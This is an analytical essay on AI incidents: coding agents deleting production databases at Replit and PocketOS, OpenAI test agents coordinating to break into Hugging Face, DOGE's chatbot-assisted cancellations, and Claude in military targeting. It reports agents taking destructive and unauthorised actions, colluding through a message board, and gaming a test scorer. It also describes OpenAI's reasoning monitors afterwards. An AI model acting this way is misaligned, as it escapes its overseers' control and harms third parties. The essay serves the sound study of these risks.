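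Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, called the deletion unacceptable and within days announced separate databases for testing and live use, better rollback, and a mode in which the agent can discuss a project without changing it. According to Replit's current guide, *Development and production databases*, the agent can read a copy of the live database but cannot change the original. Its changes to the test database's design reach the live one only after the customer publishes them, and the software first flags any that could remove data. This protection works even if the agent ignores its instructions.

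The Stack played down the incident, noting that Lemkin never published his exact prompts, that "production" was an overstatement for a hastily built pet project, and that Replit's introductory guide described the rollback he had believed impossible. These are fair points about Lemkin and about how much the loss mattered.

### A deletion that reached other people

On April 24, 2026, a similar accident hurt people who may never have heard of coding agents. It involved PocketOS, which makes software that car-rental firms use to manage bookings, payments and vehicles. Crane's *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data* gives the founder's account.

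The agent was Cursor, a popular coding tool, running Claude Opus 4.6. During a routine job in a test environment, it ran into a login problem and tried to fix it by deleting a storage volume, roughly a rented disk, at the hosting company Railway. It used an access key from a file unrelated to its task. Jer Crane had created that key to manage web addresses and did not know it could also delete data. The deletion took nine seconds. The volume held PocketOS's live data, and Railway kept the backups on the same volume.

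The next morning, a Saturday, customers arrived to collect their cars and the rental firms had no record of them. Crane restored a three-month-old copy of the data and spent the day helping the firms reconstruct bookings from payment histories, calendars and emails. Railway eventually recovered the data, according to daily.dev's summary of a post by the company, and now holds deletions for 48 hours before they become final.

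Here too, the agent's instructions forbade destructive actions that the user had not requested, and the agent produced a confession listing the rules it had broken. Crane treats the confession as evidence, but it deserves no more trust than the one at Replit. His better evidence is the command itself and what Railway's system allowed. TechSpot's *AI coding agent running Claude wiped a startup's database* reports that he blamed the surrounding systems more than the model. Railway seems to agree, judging by the title of its post, Abdelwahab's *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*.

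Replit had built its service so that the agent could change live data, but nobody at PocketOS had meant to allow that. The agent could do anything that the keys within its reach allowed, and Crane did not know what they allowed. People can therefore hand over control without deciding to. Crane also stresses that he was paying for what he considered the best model on the market, but greater ability may have made things worse, because a weaker agent might have stopped at the login problem.

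### How small error rates add up

An agent may very rarely do something destructive and still be dangerous, because it does so many things. Suppose that one action in 10,000 is destructive and that an agent takes 1,000 actions a day. If the actions are independent, the chance of at least one destructive action in a day is

1 − (1 − 1/10,000)^1,000 ≈ 0.095

or about 9.5 percent. After a week it is about 50 percent. The rate of one in 10,000 is only an illustration, but the same calculation shows how reliable an agent would have to be:

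| Share of actions that are destructive | Chance in one day | In 30 days | In a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000 | 9.5% | 95% | Almost 100% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 1.0% | 26% | 97% |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 0.1% | 3% | 31% |

These figures are for one agent. A company with 100 agents would face a 9.5 percent chance every day, even at a rate of one in a million.

The assumption of independence is probably wrong, because mistakes cluster. An agent that has confused the live database with a test copy may run one harmful command after another. Suppose destructive actions came in bursts of ten but still made up one in 10,000 actions overall. The agent would then have a bad day about once in 100 days, instead of the roughly once in ten that the 9.5 percent figure implies, but each bad day would be worse, with ten destructive actions.

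Thousands of companies may also use the same model with similar instructions, so a situation that leads one agent to make a mistake is likely to lead the others to make it too. Safeguards can fail together as well. At PocketOS, one command deleted both the live data and the backup, so multiplying the separate chances of losing each would have understated the risk of losing both.

A person who checks each command before it runs can greatly reduce these risks. A reviewer who caught nine in ten destructive commands would cut the 9.5 percent risk to about 1 percent, while one who caught only half would cut it to 4.9 percent.

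### How much freedom users give agents

Some of the best data on whether people keep checking what a coding agent does come from Anthropic's February 2026 study of its own agent, Claude Code. By default, Claude Code asks the user before it runs a command or changes a file, but users can switch this off. New users let it work without any approvals in about 20 percent of sessions, according to The Decoder. Among people who had used it about 750 times, the figure was over 40 percent, according to a summary on jc-aiwiki.

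Agents' longest stretches of work without a person stepping in are also getting longer. According to the same summary, the longest one in a thousand rose from under 25 minutes in October 2025 to over 45 minutes in January 2026. The typical stretch stayed at about 45 seconds, so most use still looks more like a conversation than unattended work.

In text that The Greek Courier (2026) reproduces, Anthropic describes the change as "a steady accumulation of trust". It also suggests that part of the change comes from people gradually adjusting a default setting to suit themselves. In addition, the users who reach 750 sessions are presumably those for whom the agent has worked well.

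Experienced users interrupt the agent in about 9 percent of turns, compared with 5 percent for people who have used it about ten times. Instead of approving each step, they seem to watch and step in when something looks wrong. This is a sensible way to supervise an agent that may spend half an hour on the wrong approach, but it would not have helped PocketOS, where the damage took nine seconds.

Having users approve every step may not help much either. Anthropic's engineers write in *How we built Claude Code auto mode* that constant requests lead to "approval fatigue", in which people stop looking closely at what they approve. The security newsletter Resilient Cyber highlights a figure that users approve 93 percent of the agent's requests, but this doesn't show carelessness, since nearly all the requests are harmless and a perfect reviewer would approve nearly all of them.

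Anthropic thinks users could reasonably give its models more freedom than they do. It calls this gap a "deployment overhang" and cites METR's estimate that Claude Opus 4.5 could complete tasks that take people nearly five hours half the time. That success rate is far too low for unsupervised access to a live database. Personal experience is also a poor guide to this risk. If one action in 10,000 were destructive, 37 percent of users would see none in their first 10,000 actions and would have good reason to feel confident.

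### The break-in at Hugging Face

Neither deletion required an agent to defeat anyone's security. The agents that attacked Hugging Face did that repeatedly, at two companies.

OpenAI was testing how well several of its models could find and exploit weaknesses in software. The agents were supposed to work separately, without access to the internet, and OpenAI had switched off some of the safeguards it uses for customers so that it could measure their full ability. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) and METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) give the main events:

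- **May:** During training, agents begin leaving messages for one another on an internal OpenAI system. One OpenAI team notices, but the people who later handle the problem don't learn what it means.
- **July 8:** During the cybersecurity test, an agent stuck on an impossible task starts a new message board and asks for help. More than 50 others join within hours.
- **July 11:** Agents begin a large-scale attack on Hugging Face. They run their own code on dozens of its servers and take some private data and passwords.
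- **July 16:** Hugging Face announces the break-in without naming OpenAI.
- **July 19 and 20:** An alert leads OpenAI to investigate its agents, which have by now also gained control of part of its own research network. It connects them to the attack.
- **July 21:** OpenAI says publicly that its models were responsible.

METR counted about 1,200 agents on the main message board, out of tens of thousands in the test. They exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files in five days, and about 700 of them took part in the attack. Greenblatt (2026), who took part in the investigation and summarized it, attributes most of the activity to a model that OpenAI used only internally. GPT-5.6 Sol accounted for roughly 5 percent.

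METR thinks the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the test's automatic scorer worked so that they could fool it, rather than to steal answers. The test asked each agent to break into a piece of software and bring back a hidden string of characters as proof. The agents soon found a way to work out the strings without doing the task, but from reading about the test, they concluded that the scorer would also check how they had obtained the strings. OpenAI's scorer didn't include that check, so the agents could have submitted the strings and passed.

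Hugging Face had concluded that the intruders wanted the answers, and Greenblatt lists getting specific solutions among the agents' lesser reasons, so the two accounts partly overlap. METR based its view on about 1,300 records of agents' actions and written reasoning. Its three investigators spent six days at OpenAI and had to rely heavily on AI tools to read them, though they describe those tools as often unreliable. Still, this reasoning is better evidence than the confessions at Replit and PocketOS, which were written after the deletions and so can't have influenced them. The agents METR studied wrote their reasoning before they acted, and each model's next command was a continuation of it.

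Their reasoning shows that some agents recognised a limit and then crossed it. One wrote that it should not do "unauthorized real infrastructure harm" and paused. Another agent then posted "GO" on the message board, and the first continued as if someone with authority had approved. The same weakness would let someone use a fraudulent invoice to change a supplier's bank details. Other agents refused to take part, and a few tried to stop the transfer of private data.

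The trouble was also heavily clustered. The great majority of the tasks agents discussed on the board were ones that no OpenAI model had ever solved. Each agent that joined made it easier for the next to join, so a calculation that treated the agents as independent would have left out almost everything important about the attack.

### What the break-in required

In 2020, GPT-3 could have deleted a database like Lemkin's if someone had run it in a loop with the same access, because the command is short and running it at the wrong moment takes no skill.

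The break-in required abilities that earlier text generators did not have. The agents found flaws the software's makers didn't know about and combined them. They divided the work, shared what they had learned and kept going for days, far beyond what AutoGPT managed in 2023. Platformer noted that the attack seemed to match OpenAI's own definition of a "critical" capability, roughly the ability to break into well-defended systems without human help. The company's policy was to halt development at that level until it had adequate safeguards.

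Despite their skill, the agents were only trying to pass a test, and they misunderstood how it worked. OpenAI thinks training contributed. During one training run for the model mainly responsible, agents increasingly searched for hidden files and probed the limits of their environment, and the training then reinforced this behaviour. OpenAI had also given them impossible tasks and had not taught them well enough to stop.

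### OpenAI's response and California's lawsuit

OpenAI called the incident a "warning shot". It paused reinforcement learning on the models it was preparing for release, locked away the model mainly responsible, and was still holding back its largest planned training run in late August. It now requires automatic monitors to check its more capable models' written reasoning whenever the models use tools in training or tests. Staff must pause the work unless they can show within 30 minutes that a severe alert is false. OpenAI had such monitors before the incident but did not run them on this test. It estimates that its current monitors would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents got into Hugging Face.

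Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) says that OpenAI missed some signs that its models were escaping from their test environments and failed to act on others.

California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI on November 16. He accuses the company of deceiving the public about safety and of developing dangerous models without the necessary safeguards, and argues that this makes it a public nuisance under state law (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*). According to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026), the complaint alleges that OpenAI told investigators about more than 80 times it lost control of agents during testing, but disclosed only 27 to the public.

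Bonta wants the court to order changes in how OpenAI works, make it surrender any profits from the practices, and impose penalties of $2,500 for each proven violation. Unless the court counts a great many violations, the changes would matter far more to OpenAI than the penalties. A company spokesman replied that the suit seems to single out OpenAI for a problem that every major AI laboratory has found. No court has ruled on the allegations, but both sides now treat a language model's behaviour as something its developer has to control.

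### How far ordinary engineering failure explains the events

Sceptics can reasonably say that none of this needs a new kind of danger to explain it. In their view, engineers gave unreliable software too much access, didn't separate systems properly and didn't watch what happened.

This explains the two deletions almost completely. A tired employee or a faulty script could have wiped either database, and ordinary precautions would have prevented the damage. This reading still supports the second half of the argument for caution, that a text generator with no grasp of what it is doing should not have unrestricted access to live data. Bender would say the same.

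Dubach argues that explanations focused only on the model are weak, because security, tools and access controls surround it. Much of the break-in also fits this view, since OpenAI's isolation had holes, its monitors weren't running, and warnings did not reach the right people. OpenAI's own follow-up tests support him too. Its models attacked infrastructure far less often when they ran with the instructions and software that customers get.

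Some observers also suspected OpenAI of boasting. In Straight Arrow's *Publicity stunt or Mea Culpa?*, the security researcher Marcus Hutchins calls OpenAI's first statement "a PR announcement first and a mea culpa second". He may be right about the tone, but the evidence for the attack doesn't depend on OpenAI's word. Five days before OpenAI admitted responsibility, Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reported an intrusion that an autonomous AI system carried out from start to finish, and Hugging Face had no obvious reason to advertise another company's model.

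The engineering explanation doesn't fully account for agents that act without permission. Replit solved its problem by removing the agent's power to change live data. But OpenAI's agents used the internet, talked to one another and entered Hugging Face's servers, though OpenAI had never given them permission to do any of these things. Bender and Alex Hanna's warnings about delegated authority don't cover damage done through access that nobody had delegated.

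Better engineering would have stopped them, but how good the engineering has to be depends on the model it has to contain. GPT-3 would never have escaped from the same test environment, so the same flaws would have done no harm. As models get better at finding weaknesses, security that was adequate one year can fail the next without anybody making a new mistake. Calling the failure "ordinary" hides this, because ordinary software doesn't search for gaps in its own restrictions.

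Matthew Butterick, a lawyer and programmer who represents plaintiffs in copyright suits over AI, has moved some way towards this view. He has long mocked predictions of a malevolent machine like Skynet in the *Terminator* films, and he still does in *Big AI to humanity* (Butterick, 2026). He finds it less plausible that an AI would design a supervirus, but he accepts that AI systems breaking out of their containers is "already happening". He thinks a catastrophe is much more likely to come from systems that fail to do what their makers intend than from malice. The attack on Hugging Face fits that description well, since agents with no apparent wish to hurt anyone broke into a company for the sake of a test score.

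The damage was small. Hugging Face found that the intruders had accessed five customer datasets, and it reported no tampering with its public models. Luck may be part of the reason, since many of the agents' runs ended early on July 12 and METR could not find out why. Hugging Face also noticed the intruders before OpenAI knew that its agents were responsible. It detected and analysed the attack largely with its own AI, and a hospital or a water company might have no such system.

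## A chatbot used to choose which government contracts and grants to cancel

In early 2025, staff of the US Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), which President Trump had set up to cut federal spending, used language models to help choose contracts and grants to cancel. These models could only return text to the staff, whereas the agents that deleted databases and broke into Hugging Face could run commands. The government then canceled hundreds of contracts at the Department of Veterans Affairs, which runs health care for veterans, and more than 1,400 grants from the National Endowment for the Humanities, which funds research, museums and archives.

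### The contracts at Veterans Affairs

An executive order in February 2025 gave Veterans Affairs 30 days to review all its contracts. Sahil Lavingia, a software engineer who spent nearly two months at DOGE, wrote a program to sort them. The investigative newsroom ProPublica obtained his code and instructions and asked experts in AI and government purchasing to examine them.

The program sent each contract to a language model twice, first to extract basic facts such as the contract's total value, and then to decide whether it was "munchable", Lavingia's word for a contract the department could cancel. Both times the model received only the first 10,000 characters, or about 2,500 words. OpenAI had models that could take more than 50 times as much text, but Lavingia said he had to use an older one that the department was already paying for.

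In the first pass, the model wrongly valued about 1,100 contracts at $34 million each, or about $37 billion in total, when some were worth only thousands. Sometimes the program had given the model an outdated version of the contract, and sometimes the model picked an irrelevant number from the page. Lavingia could have taken the correct values from a public database.

On the second pass, the main test was whether a contract directly supported patient care. Orlando Advocate's *DOGE Developed Error-Prone AI Tool to “Munch” Veterans Affairs Contracts*, a reprint of the reporting, quotes the opening of the instructions: "You are an AI assistant that analyzes government contracts." The instructions exempt computer infrastructure that directly supports patient care, but the model still marked several internet service contracts as munchable, with the explanation that an internet connection was "multiple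 layers removed from direct clinical patient care".

The model also marked more than 500 contracts because the department's own staff could supposedly do the work, although a hiring freeze kept the department from hiring anyone to do it. In one case, the model filled in every field as "not found" and still generated a reason to cancel, where a person would probably have looked for the contract. That contract was for maintaining ceiling lifts, which hospital staff use to move patients safely.

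ProPublica noticed that every time the instructions were revised to correct earlier mistakes, the model had flagged too few contracts. Lavingia thought one revision was probably made after a colleague complained that the program wasn't aggressive enough. Correcting only this kind of mistake will push a classifier towards flagging more contracts for cancellation, however good the model is.

Lavingia admitted that the program made mistakes, which he blamed on a lack of time and proper tools. His main defence was that he only produced a list. He said that department staff corrected the contract values and that nothing was cancelled "without human review". This defence is reasonable if the reviewers had time to read the contracts and the authority to keep them. But many people inside the department told ProPublica that they couldn't see who made the final decisions. Scott Amey of the Project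 on Government Oversight, a watchdog group, doubted that anyone had done the work needed to show that the cancelled contracts were wasteful. Two senators asked the department's inspector general to investigate. The department stood by its use of AI and called it "a commonsense precedent".

GIJN's *From the Panama Papers to the Epstein Files*, a notice for a webinar on investigative journalism, puts the number of cancelled contracts at about 600. They included one for gene sequencing devices used in developing cancer treatments and another for tools to measure and improve nursing care. The total covers all of the department's cancellations, regardless of the program's role in each.

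### One question about each grant

The records are much better for the humanities grants, because the people who lost them sued. The fullest account is *Opinion and Order Granting Plaintiffs’ Motion for Summary Judgment* (2026) by Colleen McMahon, the federal judge who decided the case.

Trump had ordered agencies to stop funding "diversity, equity and inclusion", or DEI, a loose term for efforts to include groups that institutions have tended to leave out. The endowment's staff rated each grant awarded under President Biden by how much it involved DEI or related subjects. On March 12, 2025, two DOGE employees, Justin Fox and Nate Cavanaugh, met the endowment's leaders and took over. Both were in their twenties, and neither had worked in government or judged humanities projects before. Fox had already searched the grant descriptions for words such as "gay", "tribal" and "equality" and sorted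 the results into "Craziest Grants" and "Other Bad Grants".

Fox then used ChatGPT to find reasons to cancel grants that the endowment's staff had rated as unrelated to DEI. He pasted in each grant's short description from a spreadsheet and asked, "Does the following relate at all to DEI?" He requested a factual reply of under 120 characters, beginning with yes or no and followed by a brief explanation. He didn't define DEI, and he later testified that he was unsure how ChatGPT interpreted the term. Neither he nor Cavanaugh read the applications.

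Some of the answers were:

| Project | Answer | ChatGPT's reason |
|---|---|---|
| Restoring the oldest building in Albany, New York | Yes | It celebrates Dutch colonial architecture and culture |
| Publishing the surviving inscribed laws of classical Rome | Yes | It adds to the understanding of Roman history and law |
| Saving recordings of Boston Pops concerts | Yes | It shares "valuable cultural heritage" |
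| A history of how the plastics industry influenced city building codes | Yes | It shows how the industry influenced officials |
| Discussions of Chinese American veterans' experiences | Yes | It recognises the veterans' contributions |
| War literature for veterans and others in West Texas | No | It "focuses on veterans" |

The wording of Fox's question is enough to explain most of ChatGPT's answers. Almost anything in the humanities relates to somebody's culture or history, so with some stretching it relates "at all" to diversity. Fox also asked for the yes or no first, so unless the model reasoned beforehand, it had already answered when it began the explanation, and the most likely text to follow "Yes" is a reason for saying yes. It is also possible, as McMahon suspects, that ChatGPT picked up from the repeated requests that the officials were looking for reasons to cancel, and supplied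 them.

Lavingia's instructions left DEI undefined too, but his program flagged very few contracts for it, probably because the first few pages of a contract rarely mention it. The same undefined term helped mark more than a thousand humanities grants. The results depended heavily on what text the officials gave the model and how they phrased the request.

### A review by someone who could not overrule it

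Fox copied the answers under the heading "DEI Rationale" in the spreadsheets he used to draw up the final lists. He sent the lists to Michael McDonald, the endowment's acting chairman, who had legal authority over its grants. McDonald did not know the reasons came from ChatGPT, and testified that he did not think AI was an appropriate tool for the job.

McDonald still noticed that some of the reasons made no sense. On April 1 he wrote to Fox that where the rationale showed no connection with DEI, there was "no justification for canceling the project's funding", but he acknowledged that the decision was Fox's. Fox and Cavanaugh rejected his advice. Between April 1 and 3, DOGE sent the cancellation notices under McDonald's name from addresses outside the endowment's email system.

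A person did check the output and found mistakes, but he no longer had the power to change the result. Officials can call this "human review" whether or not the reviewer can stop a cancellation. When they defend a system by saying that people review its output, they also need to show how often a reviewer has changed the outcome. Fox called ChatGPT's answers only an "intermediary step", but neither he nor the government could name any grant that he had kept after disagreeing with ChatGPT.

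### How far the officials relied on the model

This case seems to fit only part of the pattern of automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's suggestion despite having reason to doubt it. Fox passed on the reasons in the spreadsheet word for word, even though they were often absurd. But an official who simply trusted the machine too much would also have accepted its "no" answers.

The numbers suggest otherwise. DOGE's lists of grants to cancel had about 1,477 entries, and McMahon counts 1,057 grants that it cancelled as related to DEI. That leaves about 420 cancelled without a DEI label. DOGE spared only about 40 of the Biden-era grants, and Cavanaugh agreed in testimony that a grant related to DEI could not be among them. So roughly nine in ten of the grants without the label lost their funding too:

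420 / (420 + 40) ≈ 0.91

A DEI label was enough to end a grant, but grants without one were hardly any safer. McDonald testified that the aim was to start with "a clean slate". On the day of the first meeting, Cavanaugh had sent him a list of 1,295 Biden-era grants. About $322 million of that money was still unspent, and Cavanaugh thought the government could presumably claw it back. The officials had largely decided what they wanted before ChatGPT generated anything.

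When asked about a documentary on the Colfax Massacre, in which a white mob killed Black Americans in Louisiana in 1873, Fox said he agreed with ChatGPT that the film was DEI, because it focused on "a singular race". He gave a similar answer about a project on Jewish women whom the Nazis used as slave labour. He may have been defending himself after the fact, but he had earlier run a keyword search for much the same things.

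This makes the case a weaker example of handing over control. If DOGE would have cancelled nearly everything anyway, the model probably changed the outcome for few grants. But it made the job quick. Within three weeks, two people with no background in the humanities had a separate written reason for each of more than a thousand projects, and the result looked like a review. Writing those reasons by hand would have taken much longer, and someone would have had to think about why Roman law counted as DEI.

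A warning that chatbots make mistakes, or training in how to check them, might help an official whose automation bias leads them to believe the output. It would do little for one who wants a reason to cancel and has found a quick way to get one. People also don't always defer to a language model. The doctors in the trial that Lin describes evidently made poor use of GPT-4's correct advice. Whether people follow a machine's advice, correct or not, probably depends a good deal on what they already want or believe.

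It is more plausible that reviewers relied on the Veterans Affairs program. They had many contracts and little time, and a reviewer who saw a list with the "munchable" contracts at the top would naturally start there. If a contract's description was missing or its value was wrong, the reviewer might never find out without opening the file. It is hard to judge how much reviewers relied on the list when nobody can say who they were.

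### What the court decided

In July 2025 McMahon temporarily barred the government from giving the money to anyone else. The government first gave the court 27 documents as its full record of the decision, and none mentioned AI. After McMahon ordered a proper search, the government produced about 3,700 more in January 2026, nine months after the cancellations. These documents showed ChatGPT's role.

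On May 7, 2026, McMahon ruled the mass cancellation unlawful on three grounds. DOGE had punished grant holders for views it associated with them, which the First Amendment forbids. It had violated the Constitution's guarantee of equal protection by using race, religion, sex and other protected characteristics to pick out grants. And Congress had never given DOGE any authority over the endowment's grants.

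Lawyers for the government argued that it was carrying out the president's lawful priorities and cutting waste, and that McDonald had made the final decision. They also argued that ChatGPT was responsible for any viewpoint discrimination. McMahon compared this argument to the comedian Flip Wilson's catchphrase "The devil made me do it", and replied that ChatGPT was "the Government's chosen instrument". Officials had chosen the tool, written the question and adopted the answers, so the classifications were their own.

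All three grounds would hold even if ChatGPT had made no mistakes. McMahon listed its oddest answers at length, but she held that it didn't matter whether a label was correct. A perfect classifier would have identified the projects about Black history and Jewish women more accurately, but cancelling them because of those subjects would still have been unconstitutional. A better model would have put fewer absurd answers in the spreadsheet, which might have made it harder to challenge.

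McMahon ordered the government to withdraw the cancellation notices but did not order it to pay the grants immediately. The government appealed on July 6, 2026. The endowment's website has since posted information for grant holders on the reinstatement of their awards. Paula Krebs heads the Modern Language Association, one of the organisations that sued. She called the ruling a win "even if we don't see the money" in Reader Supported News' *The DOGE-ing of the Humanities Is Being Reversed*.

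### The argument from human frailty

A sceptic could say that people were responsible for everything that went wrong here. The model had no goals and took no action. Officials asked a bad question, liked the answers and ignored the one person who objected. On this view, if AI risk is like this, society should focus on changing how people behave and stop worrying about machines taking over.

Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025), in *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, call this the argument from human frailty. By frailty they mean the ordinary limits of people and organisations, including ignorance, bias, recklessness and selfishness. It can affect how people design a technology, how they use it and how they regulate it. They reconstruct the argument from remarks by critics in the press, roughly as follows:

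1. AI can pose an existential risk only in combination with human frailty.
2. If so, people can reduce the risk by reducing the relevant frailties.
3. So people can reduce the risk in that way.
4. There are good reasons to reduce those frailties anyway.
5. If 3 and 4 are true, there is little need to spend much on scenarios in which a very capable AI takes over.

From these it follows that there is little need to spend much on such scenarios.

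Swoboda and colleagues accept that reducing familiar human failings would reduce many serious risks from AI. They doubt the first premise, because dangers could also arise from the combined work of researchers who each behaved sensibly, or from research that AI systems carried out themselves. A defender can reply that failing to coordinate, or delegating research carelessly, is also a frailty. But if every possible failure counts as human frailty, the premise is true by definition and is no longer useful for deciding what to do.

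They also question the fifth premise. They argue that a reason to work on human failings does not rule out other work, and that finding out which failings matter most may require studying the worst scenarios. People may also be unable to overcome their failings well enough. They add that if a superintelligent AI is a real danger, humanity probably gets only one chance to respond correctly.

The DOGE case fits the first premise about as well as any case could, though the harm was far from existential. All the failures and remedies were human. Reporters obtained the code, grant holders sued, and a judge compelled officials to testify. Technical research on AI safety would not have helped much, because ChatGPT did roughly what Fox asked. Emily Bender and Alex Hanna's warning about delegated authority describes the danger better than any story about a machine with its own plans.

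The case gives less support to the second premise. The endowment already had strong protections against bad judgment: expert panels, staff and a council of private citizens assessed each application before the chair decided. Adam Wolfson, a senior official with about two decades there, could remember only a couple of cancelled grants. DOGE bypassed all of this in three weeks. That gives reason to doubt that working on the people is easier than working on AI, since the people in charge here didn't want to be corrected, and undoing their decision took a lawsuit that is still under appeal.

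The argument from human frailty applies to the break-in at Hugging Face only in the trivial sense that OpenAI's staff made mistakes. A rule that a named official must approve every use of a model's output would have prevented the grant cancellations, if anyone had enforced it, but it would not have stopped agents that used access nobody had given them. The two cases therefore need different precautions, and the argument supports only some of them.

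### Scale and reversibility

The cancellations caused ordinary harms, many of them reversible, rather than a catastrophe. Scholars lost income, and some had already taken leave from their jobs, as their grants required. One lost a fellowship at the Massachusetts Historical Society. The cancelled contracts at Veterans Affairs may have made some patients' care worse.

Using the same methods on more decisions would increase the harm. Veterans Affairs receives over 2 million disability claims a year and takes 130 days on average to decide one. In March 2025 a senior official there told DOGE that a small pilot had processed 3 percent of recent claims within 30 days, and that the department wanted to raise this to 30 percent and beyond through AI, other automation and changes in procedure. Thirty percent would be about 600,000 claims a year. If a system wrongly refused 1 percent of them, 6,000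 veterans a year would go without money they were owed. People would have good reason to be angry, but most of the refusals could still be reversed on appeal.

Errors like these would cause a catastrophe only if the damage became permanent before anyone could correct it. McMahon's first order came just under four months after the cancellations, and her final ruling came 13 months after them. Most humanities projects can survive a delay of that length, but a hospital that loses its oxygen supply cannot wait even a day. If officials used a model to check every supply contract in a national health system with the same instructions, and other software automatically cancelled the contracts it flagged, one badly worded question could cut off many hospitals at once. This could happen with a model no more capable than the one that failed to recognise a ceiling lift.

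Neither Veterans Affairs nor the endowment built anything like that. People still handled the cancellations, and government purchasing was slow enough that others had time to object. That protection is weakest where officials act on a model's output within minutes and cannot undo the result, as when a military uses a model to choose what to bomb.

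## Language models in military targeting and war games

On February 28, 2026, the first day of the US-Israeli war on Iran, the United States struck more than 1,000 targets. Its officers planned the strikes with the Maven Smart System, a targeting program from the software company Palantir that included Anthropic's language model Claude. Two of the missiles hit an elementary school in the southern town of Minab. A strike can't be reversed, so it matters how much the software contributed to this one. The public evidence on this is poor, and hardly any of it concerns Claude.

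### What Maven does and where Claude fits

The Pentagon began Project Maven in 2017 to search drone video for possible targets. Google worked on it first but withdrew in 2018 after employees objected, according to Defense One's *What the Claude AI chatbot really does for CENTCOM* (2026), and Palantir took over. The Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, cited in Klare's *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* (2026), says the system now combines radar signals, satellite and drone images and electronic communications in one display, works out which unit could best strike a target, and proposes a weapon and a direction of attack. CSIS's *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?* describes public demonstrations in which a user picks a target that the software has detected, compares weapons by time, distance and fuel, orders the strike and watches the result.

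Most of this does not involve a language model. The parts that recognise objects in images are older and have their own weaknesses. Air Force Times cites 2024 Pentagon data in which Maven identified objects correctly about 60 percent of the time, compared with 84 percent for human analysts.

Claude was added to Maven in late 2024, and accounts of how it is used there conflict. Olson (2026), in *Claude AI Helped Bomb Iran. But How Exactly?*, relays a Wall Street Journal report that Central Command, the US command for the Middle East, used Claude for "intelligence assessments, target identification and simulating battle scenarios". Defense One concludes that Claude does not recommend targets and mainly helps people operate Maven's other parts. Albergotti (2026), in *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike*, cites sources who say that Claude scans and summarises documents.

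The difference between these jobs may be smaller than it sounds. If an officer reads a summary of the file on a building before deciding whether to strike it, the summary can determine the decision even if it contains no recommendation.

The military used xAI's Grok in Maven as well as Claude, according to a government legal brief reported in Outlook India's *US Military Deployed Elon Musk's Grok AI For Iran Airstrikes*. Hours before the war began, President Trump had ordered federal agencies to stop using Claude, after Anthropic refused to allow its use in fully autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans. The military kept using Claude while waiting for a replacement, according to sources in a Washington Post report reprinted by The News as *Anthropic's AI tool Claude central to US campaign in Iran* (2026).

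### The school in Minab

The school building once belonged to an Iranian naval base. Satellite images show that by 2016 a wall separated it from the base and it had its own entrances. A sports field and brightly painted walls were added around then or later. According to The New York Times (2026), the Defense Intelligence Agency gave Central Command data that still labelled the building a military target.

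The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets* explains that one analyst had noticed the changes in 2019 but recorded them in a tool with no link to the official target database, which dates from the 1980s and still relies heavily on manual entry.

A UN fact-finding mission counted 157 dead, 123 of them children, though Iranian state media gave higher figures. The mission concluded that the school was the intended point of impact and found reasonable grounds to believe the United States had committed a war crime. The White House rejected the report. Gulf News' *UN-backed experts cite possible US war crimes in Iran strikes* says the administration has not directly accepted responsibility. KEYT reports that the findings of the Pentagon's inquiry reached Central Command in April. The Pentagon had still not published them by November 26, when *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed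 by AI* (O'Connor, 2026) reviewed the case.

Most of what outsiders know about the software's role therefore comes from unnamed officials, whose accounts differ. In March, officials told The New York Times that new technology was unlikely to have caused the error. Albergotti's sources blamed human analysts who had missed the changes at the site. In September, Bloomberg published an investigation based on accounts from people involved in the Pentagon's inquiry. According to the summary in EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026), Maven included the school among the sites it recommended for the first day, and some Central Command staff trusted its recommendations too much.

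These accounts are compatible. People failed to correct a record, the software turned it into a recommendation, and other people approved that recommendation. The accounts differ on how much the software's step mattered.

Palantir told Bloomberg that it "is not responsible for the underlying data nor identifying intelligence deficiencies", and that there was no evidence its software was at fault. The fullest available version of this reply is in *Pentagon Blames AI for Strike on Iranian School That Killed 123 Children* (Erfan, 2026), from a newsletter openly hostile to the administration. Citing the same investigation, Erfan adds that some staff had expected Maven to flag outdated intelligence, and that Palantir added a function to look for it after the strike. The addition suggests that the staff had been relying on a check Maven didn't have, though it isn't an admission of fault.

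The claims have very different support:

| Claim | Who makes it | Response |
|---|---|---|
| US forces used Maven to help choose targets | Named US officials | No dispute |
| A US missile hit the school | Unnamed US officials, an Associated Press investigation, the UN mission | The administration has not directly accepted responsibility |
| Maven recommended the site, and some staff trusted it too much | People involved in the Pentagon inquiry, through Bloomberg | Palantir says there is no evidence its software was at fault |
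| Claude helped put the school on the list | Critics, who infer it from Claude's presence in Maven | Anthropic's chief executive says he does not know what role Claude played |

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, said in June that he did not know whether Claude was involved in hitting a school in Iran, according to *Anthropic CEO doesn't know if Claude hit Iran school* (Stan, 2026). His statement doesn't establish whether Claude was involved, but it suggests that a company can supply a model for use in war and be unable to find out what the model did there.

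There are good reasons to leave AI out of the explanation for the Minab strike. Crootof (2026), in *Blame the Pentagon, Not AI, for Preventable Targeting Mistakes*, compares it with two US strikes in Afghanistan, one that killed at least 42 people at a medical facility in 2015 and one that killed ten civilians in 2021. Albergotti goes further and argues that more AI might have saved the children, since a simple internet search would have found the school. Software probably could have caught this particular mistake, but it is unclear whether anyone would have used it to check.

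### What a human final decision requires

Admiral Brad Cooper, the head of Central Command, promised in March that "humans will always make final decisions on what to shoot". The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Iranian school was on U.S. target list* (2026), a reprint of Washington Post reporting, describes the usual procedure, in which staff nominate a target, legal advisers review it, and a commander, usually a three-star officer, approves it. Even if a person approved every strike, the approval would protect the people in a building only if that person had time to examine the target, could see information that might show the target was wrong, and was free to refuse.

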